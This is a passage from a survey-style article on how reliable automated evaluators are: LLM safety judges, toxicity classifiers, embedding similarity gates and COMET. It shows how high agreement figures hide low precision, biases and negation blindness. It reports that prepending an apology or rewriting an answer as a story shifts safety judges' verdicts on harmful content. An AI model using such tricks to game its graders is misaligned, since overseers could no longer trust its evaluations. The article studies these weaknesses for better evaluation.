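But this removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The harmless responses that remained were ones StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged as harmful, and other judges tend to make the same mistakes. StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset however good it was, because it had flagged every response in it. The "coin flip" in the title is therefore partly a result of how the responses were sampled.

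The sample also excludes any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so nobody knows how many there were or how many the other four judges would have caught. The study can show that attack success rates include many false positives, but it cannot give the true rates, because counting any missed harmful responses would raise them.

Some of the measured errors may reflect different definitions of harm. The graders counted a partial answer with heavy caveats as harmful, but a judge built around another policy might reasonably accept it. The labels seem fairly reliable, although the researchers rechecked only 90 of the 4,272 they had paid for, and agreed with 95% of the 90.

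The proposed remedy also has a selection problem. The researchers ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the judges rated responses to them and kept the top 41, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Selecting requests this way raises accuracy on the same data even if the judges did well on some of them only by luck. The researchers checked that the ranking was consistent across attacks and models, but new responses would be a better test.

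The result is still relevant because an attack's success rate depends on flagged responses, and only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged here were harmful. For comparing attacks, that precision is probably more useful than the overall accuracy.

### Why other studies report agreement above 90%

Several recent papers found 93% to 98% agreement between a scorer and human raters. This need not contradict the coin-flip result, because a single judge can produce both. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 responses, 300 are harmful. One judge flags 1,000 of the 10,000 with a precision of 22%, and a second judge grades the full set.

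| | Harmful | Harmless | Second judge is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge flagged | 220 | 780 | 132 harmful, 390 harmless |
| First judge did not flag | 80 | 8,920 | 20 harmful, 8,831 harmless |

Among the flagged responses, the second judge correctly labels about 60% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy on a balanced sample of them would be 55%. Across all 10,000 responses it is right 9,373 times, or 94%, because thousands of them are easy refusals. Cohen's kappa for the full set is only 0.30, and precision is 24%, which means that about three in four of the responses it labels harmful are harmless. A paper could correctly report 94% agreement on a random sample, but readers could not learn this error rate from that figure.

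*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee et al., 2025) tested six language models in English and four languages or dialects used in Singapore. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was hateful, and it agreed with human judgments on 93.25% of 400 randomly chosen texts. When the models replied to hateful remarks without any examples in the prompt, 25 of the 30 measured rates of hateful replies were below the judge's 6.75% disagreement rate, and many were below 1%. The overall disagreement rate is therefore very little help in judging whether a rate of 0.3% is accurate. It matters a great deal how many of the 27 disagreements were false alarms, but the paper does not break them down. GPT-4o mini was also one of the six models tested, and it had some of the lowest rates.

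Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, give enough detail to show what a high figure can hide. They edited models' weights to make them refuse harmful requests, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the responses, and had two people check 100 responses in each of several settings. Here are the counts for one English test.

| | Gemini: unsafe | People: unsafe | Agreement |
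|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 84 | 88 | 96% |
| After editing | 7 | 3 | 96% |

Gemini and the human raters disagreed on four responses each time, and their counts of unsafe responses also differed by four, so the errors in each round must all have been of the same kind. Before the edit, Gemini missed four unsafe responses and raised no false alarms. Afterwards it raised four false alarms and missed nothing, so its precision fell from 100% to 43% while agreement stayed at 96%. Kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The evaluation still reached the right conclusion because the edit had a very large effect. But with only three to seven unsafe responses left, the same check could not support a comparison between two good methods.

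Dong and colleagues also found that some edited models answered by endlessly repeating text, such as the word "Car", and that the classifier counted these answers as safe. Human raters asked only whether a response is unsafe would presumably agree, so high agreement would not show that the question was too narrow. The researchers used a separate detector for repetition, but they ran the human check only on the model that repeated itself least, so the classifier's accuracy on the other five models is uncertain.

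Error rates can also vary between sources of text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, used GPT-5.4-mini to find toxic posts about AI on Reddit. On 766 posts labelled by three researchers, its kappa was 0.72, the highest of the eight language models they tried. Half of the posts came from communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and half from general communities about AI. Error rates can be calculated separately for each half from the error counts.

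| | Conflict communities | General communities |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 105 of 382 | 7 of 384 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 97.7% |
| False-positive rate | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Precision | 77% | 42% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The scorer has higher accuracy in the general communities than in the conflict communities, but lower precision and kappa. Prevalence explains most of this, but the false-positive rate is also almost five times as high in the conflict communities, presumably because angry arguments contain more borderline posts. With the error rates from the conflict communities, the scorer's precision in the general ones would have been about 14% instead of 42%. So an evaluator cannot assume that error rates measured in one community will hold in another and adjust only for prevalence. These figures are rough because the general half contains only 7 toxic posts, which is also why the researchers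 did not calculate a kappa between raters there. People wrote these posts, so the results may not carry over to the output of language models.

A human check of automatic scores can be too small to be informative. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activations to reduce toxicity and measured the effect with Detoxify. Two people also rated a sample of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. Average human-rated toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, which the researchers took as confirmation of the automatic scores. But the difference amounts to about three outputs in 60, and the two raters disagreed with each other on about eight. Chance alone would often produce a difference of this size, so the ratings don't establish whether toxicity really fell.

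### When the raters disagree

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about toxicity. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Each response received about three ratings on each of five scales, including toxicity. The ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. The disagreement is less severe than that figure suggests, because even a 4 and a 5 count as different, and three people choosing at random from five options would differ 96% of the time.

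Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, but raters with the same background also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men, and it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every political and ethnic group the researchers compared. Most of the disagreement is within groups, so recruiting a more uniform panel would not remove it.

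Disagreement among raters limits how well any scorer can match them. If 70% of people would call a text toxic, two randomly chosen raters agree about it 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). A scorer that always gives the majority view agrees with a random rater 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. A scorer can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being any better at identifying toxicity than they are.

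Taking a majority vote of three raters helps less than one might hope. The vote will come out as toxic with probability

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3\approx0.78$$

On such texts, a scorer that perfectly predicted the view of the wider population would still be marked wrong 22% of the time, so part of the measured error is the panel's sampling error. This matters most for the borderline outputs that remain after detoxification, and little for obvious insults or plain refusals, where nearly everyone agrees.

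Zhang and colleagues' three raters resolved their disagreements through discussion. Before the discussion, the raters had a kappa of 0.69 on posts from the conflict communities, the same as the scorer's kappa against the final labels for those posts. This comparison makes the scorer look somewhat better relative to a human rater than it is. Discussion removes slips and settles borderline cases, so the final labels should be easier to match than one person's first impression.

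Some disagreements come from unclear instructions. Welbl and colleagues list cases that their raters found ambiguous: neutral reports of war or crime, quotations of toxic text, satire, discriminatory political opinions, rudeness towards Nazis, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to judge when a language model wrote the text, because the model belongs to no group. A rule for each case would raise agreement among raters, but two evaluators could write opposite rules about quotations and both get consistent labels. A scorer trained under one rule would then look accurate to the first evaluator and poor to the second. Welbl and colleagues adapted Perspective's own rating instructions, so their raters and the scorer had a shared definition of toxicity. The false positives they found are therefore stronger evidence of scorer error.

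Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting discards it. When they trained models to be less toxic, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for using only responses on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, which may explain part of the advantage but probably not all of it, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229 while leaving one label per response, as a majority vote does. GPT-4o mini measured the toxicity in all these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

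## Experiments with edited text: what toxicity scorers react to

Comparisons with human ratings show how often a scorer is wrong, but they rarely show why. If a scorer wrongly flags many comments that mention gay people, the cause could be the word "gay" or an angrier tone than average. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one feature of a text, such as a word or the tone, keeping the rest, and scoring both versions. If people would judge the two versions equally toxic but the score changes, the scorer is reacting to something other than toxicity.

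The method depends on the edit not changing how toxic the text is, which researchers can check by having people rate the edited versions. It also needs a baseline, because a language model may give two different verdicts on the same text. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its safety verdicts when they repeated the run, even with the randomness setting at zero.

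### Identity, dialect and language

Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests of Perspective, published by Dixon and colleagues in 2018, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just for naming an identity. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the classifier learned to treat such words as signs of abuse because they appeared disproportionately often in the abusive comments used for training. This may also explain the false positives that Welbl and colleagues found in outputs containing the word "gay".

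The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. The study compared different tweets, not two versions of the same tweet, so differences in content could explain part of the gap. In a test closer to an edit, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect became less likely to call the same text offensive, so some of the bias was already in the human labels.

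Language can matter even more. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Scores can also be too high, as with German text, which scored as more toxic than comparable content in other languages.

Newer scorers still have some of these problems. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, an open classifier from Unitary, scores African-American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. The effect of this gap is hard to judge without the scores themselves. A ratio of 1.8 could mean scores of 0.09 and 0.05, which no common threshold would separate, or 0.72 and 0.40, which fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold.

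For identity terms, the main problem in some current language models is that they miss hateful sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group they name. Four current language models from Chinese developers each had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95% on the whole suite.

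On harmless templates, the named group made little difference. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 sentences about Black people that it wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

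On hateful templates, two models missed attacks on women more often than identical attacks on the other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech, but when "women" replaced "trans people", it treated the sentence as only strong personal dislike. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare kinds of abuse would underestimate hatred of women, and could not detect this error from the model's high overall accuracy.

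Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigration status. The gap for women barely changed, while Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general and safety-specific judges and found that they can learn from new information but seldom change a verdict when the safety definition in the prompt conflicts with their own. Rewriting the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to remove a bias.

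The language gap also persists. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open scorers in eleven languages on two kinds of sentences: hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as those quoting hate speech to object to it. The safety model Qwen3Guard 8B missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Its AUROC was 0.84 in English but only 0.54 in Hindi, close to chance. A smaller version did much worse in nine of the languages but about equally badly in Arabic and Hindi, so a larger model did not solve the problem there. Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so this test is somewhat outside its purpose. The hateful and harmless sentences are also not matched pairs, so the results are weaker evidence about causes than those from the HateCheck templates.

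### The word "you"

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that language models treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. They used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters had called it toxic, which was true of 7.6%. Two language models labelled the full set, and five others labelled a sample of about 61,000.

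Here are the false-positive rates for comments without "you" and for comments that use "you" or a related word, such as "your", at least four times.

| | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku flags 22% of all comments, about three times as many as the crowd, which partly explains its high rates. But when Yue and Vance made each of the seven models flag only as many comments as the crowd did, each model still wrongly flagged comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as comments with none.

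People who write "you" four times may be arguing, so these figures alone don't show that the word is the cause. But the pattern persisted among comments of similar length. It also persisted among comments in which no rater saw anything toxic or insulting, where Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 8.3% to 42.9%.

To test whether the word "you" itself affects Haiku's judgments, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" or "them", and "your" with "their". Haiku called "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy." toxic, but not the same comment with "they". They made these edits in replies that contained "you", were at least two levels deep in a thread and had been rated toxic by fewer than 20% of raters. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments of this kind raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

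The rule sometimes produces broken English, such as "them're", which could also affect the verdict. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once with "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions, almost the same difference as before.

The word "you" causes false positives, but it explains only part of the pattern in the table. Haiku's rate is 39 points higher for comments with four or more "you"s, and rewriting those comments lowers it by 12 points. The rest presumably comes from what tends to accompany "you", such as open disagreement, or from signs of direct address that remain after the edit, such as "Dude".

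Nobody rated the edited comments, which is a weakness of the experiment. People might also find "You're lecturing a fence post" ruder than "They're lecturing a fence post". The edit also lowered Haiku's flag rate on truly toxic comments, from 74.0% to 65.1%, and some of those insults may be milder in the third person. A real difference in rudeness is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a single rater's false-positive rate is only 4 points higher on comments with four or more uses of "you" than on comments with none.

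### How the bias creates a false trend

Researchers use toxicity scores to study whether discussions get more hostile as they go on. One measure of how far a discussion has gone is reply depth, which is 0 for a comment that starts a thread, 1 for a reply to it, 2 for a reply to that reply, and so on. Deeper comments address someone more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23% contain "you" or a related word at depth 0, and 61% do at depth 6 or more. If a scorer over-flags "you", its false-positive rate can rise with depth.

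Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. The scorer catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level. At depth $d$, the flagged share is

$$0.8\times0.10+(0.05+0.01d)\times0.90=0.125+0.009d$$

Toxicity seems to rise by 0.9 points per level, although it does not rise at all.

Haiku's labels on the real comments produce almost the same slope, +0.93 points per level. With the crowd's labels, toxicity falls slightly, by 0.12 points per level. By the fifth level, Haiku's slope amounts to an increase of 4.7 points, which is large in a collection where 7.6% of comments are toxic. In the smaller sample, the rewriting rule reduced the difference between Haiku's slope and the crowd's from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. In the full set, the difference disappeared when Yue and Vance compared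 only comments with the same number of "you"s.

The crowd raters saw each comment without the one it answered, so they might have missed hostility that depends on context. But other raters had seen the preceding comment for about 9,900 of the replies, and in their labels, toxicity also fell slightly with depth. The false rise grew when Yue and Vance showed Haiku the preceding comment, when they told it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and most of all when they let it reason at length before answering.

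Over-flagging "you" does not always produce a false trend. When the models flagged as many comments as the crowd, six of the seven overstated the slope, by 0.18 to 0.49 points per level, but Gemma 3 27B showed no clear distortion. Detoxify also over-flags "you", but its slope was close to zero, and the over-flagging adds only a few points to its false-positive rate.

### Why high agreement did not guarantee the right conclusion

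Yue and Vance prove that Cohen's kappa barely constrains the slope. A scorer that flags as many comments as the crowd calls toxic and has a kappa of 0.9, far higher than any of the seven models, still disagrees with the crowd on about 17,600 of the 1.25 million comments. Half of these errors are false positives and half are misses. Kappa depends on the number of errors but not on where in the threads they occur. If all the false positives are on the deepest comments and all the misses are at depth 0, the measured slope is +1.65 points per level. If the two are swapped, it is −1.30. With a kappa of 0.5, the measured slope can be anywhere from −3.02 to +7.12.

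These are the extreme possibilities, and real errors rarely follow such a neat pattern. In six of the seven sets of conversations that Yue and Vance studied, scorers with a higher kappa usually distorted the slope less. Scorers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a trend. On the news comments, the language models' kappas were between 0.10 and 0.33, below a single rater's 0.43, so ordinary validation would have been enough to raise concern.

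It would not have shown which model to choose, though. When Haiku rated toxicity from 0 to 100 and both models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku had a higher kappa than Gemma (0.31 against 0.26). But toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's ratings, while it fell in both Gemma's and the crowd's.

A standard remedy is to measure the scorer's error rates on a labelled sample and correct for them. If the rates are the same at every depth, errors shrink the slope by the factor TPR − FPR, just as they shrink the gap between two systems, and dividing by this factor restores it. Haiku's rates are 65.1% and 18.8%, which gives

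$$\frac{0.93}{0.651-0.188}\approx2.0$$

The division in the correction more than doubles the false rise. It would be right if the errors had weakened a real trend, but here the errors created the trend. Checking the error rates at each depth would avoid this, but requires human labels at every depth. Yue and Vance also propose an estimator that chooses which comments people should label.

### Tone and style in safety judgments

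An apology can change how LLM judges rate the safety of an answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of answers to safety-related prompts and left the answers unchanged, including any harmful content. Eleven LLM judges then compared the versions with and without the apology and could call a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology more often than the original, by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, while Command R Plus was almost neutral.

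This test overstates the practical effect. The apology is the only difference between the two answers, so even a slight preference can decide every pair. In a more realistic test, the answers came from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that model's win rate rose by 15 points, enough to reverse a close comparison. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, 29 points, when Claude 3 Haiku was the judge. Rewording answers to make them longer, which many people suspect impresses judges, changed win rates by less than 2.5 points.

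Larger models agreed with human raters more often but were not consistently harder to influence with edits. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than most single judges but still reacted to apologies and order. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may differ for current judges.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, while Llama Guard 3's did not rise. With only 50 harmful answers, the increase for HarmBench's judge amounts to 12 answers, so its exact size is uncertain.

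The story style also lowered the HarmBench judge's false-positive rate, from 22% to 14%. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 20% of the time, but one writes in the original style and the other in the story style. With these error rates, the judge would flag 35% of the first model's answers and 24% of the second's, making the second model look much safer.

### What edits cannot show

An editing experiment measures how strongly a scorer reacts to a feature, but the effect on an evaluation also depends on how common the feature is in real outputs. Adding an apology to every answer of a single model produced the 15-point shift. If one model apologised in only 10% more of its answers than another, the shift would be closer to 1.5 points. To estimate the bias in a comparison, an evaluator has to count the feature in both models' outputs.

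The reaction can differ between kinds of text. Yue and Vance found that Haiku also over-flags comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, by 2.9 to 7.8 points when asked about the type of abuse that people had labelled there. But in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party anyway, a "you" did not raise its false-positive rate, although turns with three or more were still somewhat more likely to be flagged. The large effect on news comments is therefore a poor guide to how much the bias would distort an evaluation of chatbot answers.

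An experiment with edited text tests only the features that someone thought to edit. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models that Wang and Song tested, changed its verdict on only 0.9% of hateful templates when the named group changed. But it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, which swapping the group would not have revealed.

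## Tests of whether similarity scores track meaning

Researchers can also test similarity scores by editing text. Changing "withhold the drug" to "administer the drug" keeps most of the words but reverses the meaning, so a score that tracks meaning should fall sharply. In tests, scores often fall very little, even though the same kinds of scores can agree well with human ratings of ordinary text.

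### How a similarity score grades an answer

LlamaIndex, a popular framework for building applications with language models, includes a grader that by default accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this default in the installed code, along with fixed cutoffs for other decisions. LangChain, a similar framework, has a filter that treats documents as redundant when their similarity reaches 0.95, and some caches reuse a stored answer at 0.8.

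The same similarity cutoff can be strict for one embedding model and lax for another. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated (0 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). Most embedding models gave these pairs cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 models gave them between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 model, a cutoff of 0.8 could accept an answer that has little to do with the reference.

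An average cosine is just as hard to interpret on its own. *From Documents to Dialogue* (Mukherjee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of 0.89 between an improved Adobe chatbot's answers and answers that experts had judged fully relevant. The scores come from BERT, which was not trained for comparing texts by cosine. Without the average for irrelevant answers, readers can't tell whether 0.89 is high.

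BERTScore compares the vectors of individual tokens, which depend on the words around them. It finds the most similar reference token for each token of the answer, and the most similar answer token for each token of the reference. For answer tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and reference tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$,

$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(a_i,r_j)\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(a_i,r_j)$$

The final score is usually the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe" and the answer is "the drug is not safe". With invented but plausible cosines, the matches are:

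| Answer token | Best match in the reference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| the | the | 0.98 |
| drug | drug | 0.97 |
| is | is | 0.95 |
| not | is | 0.60 |
| safe | safe | 0.90 |

$P$ averages all five cosines and is 0.88. $R$ averages only the four reference tokens, each of which has an exact counterpart in the answer, so it is 0.95 and the "not" doesn't affect it. The final score is 0.91. A correct answer with different wording, "this medicine is harmless", might have best matches of 0.75, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.80 and score 0.83, lower than the contradiction's score. Some versions of BERTScore give rare words more weight, as Lan and colleagues describe, but "not" is a common word, so this weighting would reduce its effect even further.

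COMET and other learned metrics also start from embeddings, but another part of the network uses them to predict a human rating. Such a metric could learn that a missing "not" is a serious error if its training data contained enough examples. COMET-22 learned mostly from human ratings that WMT, an annual machine translation conference, collected from 2017 to 2019 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

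### Why negated sentences get similar embeddings

A sentence and its negation have the same topic and nearly the same words. If a model averages token vectors, adding "not" to a ten-word sentence gives an average of eleven vectors, ten of which belong to words in both versions. Those ten vectors can change with the context, but training often does little to reward large changes.

The usual scale for human similarity ratings partly explains why a sentence and its negation can get a high similarity score. A score of 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share only a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. Cao points out that the scale is mostly about topic and doesn't mention negation. The benchmarks for comparing embedding models also emphasise tasks such as search and clustering. In search, high similarity between a sentence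 and its negation is often useful, because someone who asks whether a drug is safe wants to find the document that says it isn't.

Cao used an automatic tool to negate sentences from a standard similarity benchmark. For one sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", people had given a paraphrase a similarity of 0.96. But eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same cosine similarity.

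That example is worse than the typical case. Across all pairs that people had rated above 0.8, eight recent embedding models gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than the negation 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Cao also found that in 99% of cases, a sentence scored closer to its own negation than to a nearly unrelated sentence. People using the same scale would probably agree with this ordering, since a negation at least has the same topic, so the result is hardly an error. Nobody rated the negated pairs, so the study cannot show how far their cosine scores are from human judgments.

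A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms, so a model has to match "not dangerous" with "safe". It has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. The eight recent models averaged 59%, while two older ones scored 31% and 35%. One model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 82%, but another of the same size scored 59%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

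Much of the missing information is already in the embeddings. A cosine is a sum of contributions from all the dimensions, so Cao measured how much each dimension helped to separate paraphrases from negations and gave the helpful ones more weight. If $\bar v_k$ is the average help from dimension $k$, its weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

where a larger $a$ shifts more weight to the helpful dimensions. With weights learned from only 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the average accuracy on that test rose to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations raised it by only about 2 points, so a correction for one kind of reversal may not work for another.

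### Separating wording from meaning

Cao compared negations, which differ from the original by a word or so, with paraphrases, which usually differ by more. A high score for a negation could therefore mean that the model's scores don't depend on meaning, or only that they depend heavily on wording. Frias's audit of August 2026 separates these explanations by varying both meaning and wording. The invented example below applies this design to the instruction "Close the valve before starting the pump".

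| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Shut the valve before starting the pump | Make sure flow is shut off first, then turn on the motor |
| Opposite meaning | Open the valve before starting the pump | Turn on the motor while flow is still running |

Frias measured how close two wordings are by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. This ratio is 5/7 (0.71) for each sentence in the left column and about 0.06 or 0.07 for those on the right. A score that depends only on wording would be similar for the two sentences in each column, while one that depends only on meaning would be similar for the two in each row.

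The audit used 20 original texts, ten for deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct and ten for deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each original had four variants, making 80 pairs. Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models, using two different settings for some models.

AUROC for distinguishing close from distant wording was between 0.975 and 1.000. AUROC for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite meaning, with wording held constant, was between 0.440 and 0.815. The gap is partly due to Frias's choice of very different wordings. On pairs whose wordings differed less, AUROC for wording was between 0.62 and 0.93.

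The embedding models also differed a lot. When Frias compared full reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words, the two best models reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so they do represent reversals, at least in short instructions. The configuration Frias found in a deployed system was near chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

That system used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning, and flagged any rewrite that scored below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them, since the lowest score was 0.832. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and it scored 0.9608. The check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. A stricter cutoff would have helped very little, since even the best one, chosen with knowledge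 of the right answers, had a balanced accuracy below 0.58.

On the second of two sets of edits, similarity scores did worse on some other changes than on negations. AUROC was 0.442 for negations, 0.125 for edits that weakened a "must" to a "should", and 0.067 for changed quantities or units. Weakened instructions therefore usually scored as more similar to the original than faithful rewrites did. There were few edits of each kind, so the exact order is uncertain.

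With its default cutoff of 0.8, LlamaIndex's grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in Frias's pairs, depending on the embedding model. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. By the formula for comparing two systems, a system that was truly 10 points more accurate than another would score only 0.25 to 1.75 points higher. The lead would probably shrink less in ordinary evaluations, because half of Frias's wrong answers are worded almost the same as the original, and many real wrong answers are easier to spot.

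### How a test set can exaggerate the problem

People who write test examples by hand tend to reverse a sentence by changing one word and to paraphrase it by rewriting everything. In the valve table, such a test compares only the bottom left sentence with the top right one. On this kind of test, Frias got an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases (nine configurations on two tasks) and at most 0.04 in the others. An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did. The same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815 on the balanced set.

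Frias made this mistake too. In an early comparison, reversing a text moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases. When the reversed and restated versions were equally close in wording to the original, reversing the text moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and Frias withdrew the claim.

The unbalanced test may still predict quite well how a deployed check will perform, because real errors often change a single word and real paraphrases often change most of the words. But it cannot show whether a different embedding model would do better. Cao's models probably had less extreme results because many paraphrases in that benchmark share many words with the original, as the polar bear pair does.

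The audit is small, with 10 pairs per design cell for each task, and most of the individual confidence intervals for meaning include chance. Frias is the only author. One language model wrote the pairs, mostly as short software or clinical instructions, and a single annotator labelled them. The audit covers one deployed system from start to finish. It is good evidence that the failure occurs, but it can't show how often it occurs in other systems.

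### Wrong numbers and names in COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found a similar weakness in COMET by using it to choose translations. A translation model generated 100 versions of each sentence, and COMET scored each version against the others as if they were references. They selected the version with the highest average score. Like best-of-n sampling, this favours errors that the scorer fails to detect. In one case, the selected translation said a musician left a band in 1980, but the correct year was 1970.

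About 7% of the numbers were wrong in translations that the 2020 version of COMET selected, and about 17% were wrong in those that the 2021 version selected. Fewer than 5% were wrong in translations selected using BLEU or chrF++, which count shared sequences of words or characters.

The researchers then edited human translations and measured how far the COMET score fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, and changing a person's name by 0.068. Changing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232, about six times as much as changing a number. The drops were larger when they used human references, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. Wrong numbers therefore lower COMET scores, but so little that a translation with the wrong year can score higher than a correct one with slightly worse phrasing.

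Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with deliberate errors to the training data and lowered the ratings of those translations. The retrained COMET chose translations with fewer wrong numbers, but BLEU and chrF++ still did better overall, and COMET still penalized single-digit changes too little. The researchers suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, represents different numbers in very similar ways.

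These results cover one language pair, English and German, and versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021. COMET-22 has additional training data but still uses XLM-RoBERTa. xCOMET, a later related metric, marks the errors it finds and rates their severity, so it could flag a wrong number. But *In the Blind* (2026) found that xCOMET marked over nine times as many errors as a human annotator and rated many minor ones as major or critical. Neither change shows that the problem is gone, so an evaluator who cares about numbers would have to repeat the test on the current version.

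### How well the scores match human ratings

Similarity scores match human judgments much more closely on ordinary text. The eight recent models in Cao's study had correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 with human similarity ratings. *VakyArth* (2026) compared learned metrics with human ratings of 416 translations in four Indian languages. COMET had a rank correlation of 0.86, while the newer xCOMET and MetricX both had about 0.79. Agreement was weakest where a translation sounded fluent but lost something implied or changed what a word referred to. Each language had only one rater, so the ratings partly reflect that person's habits.

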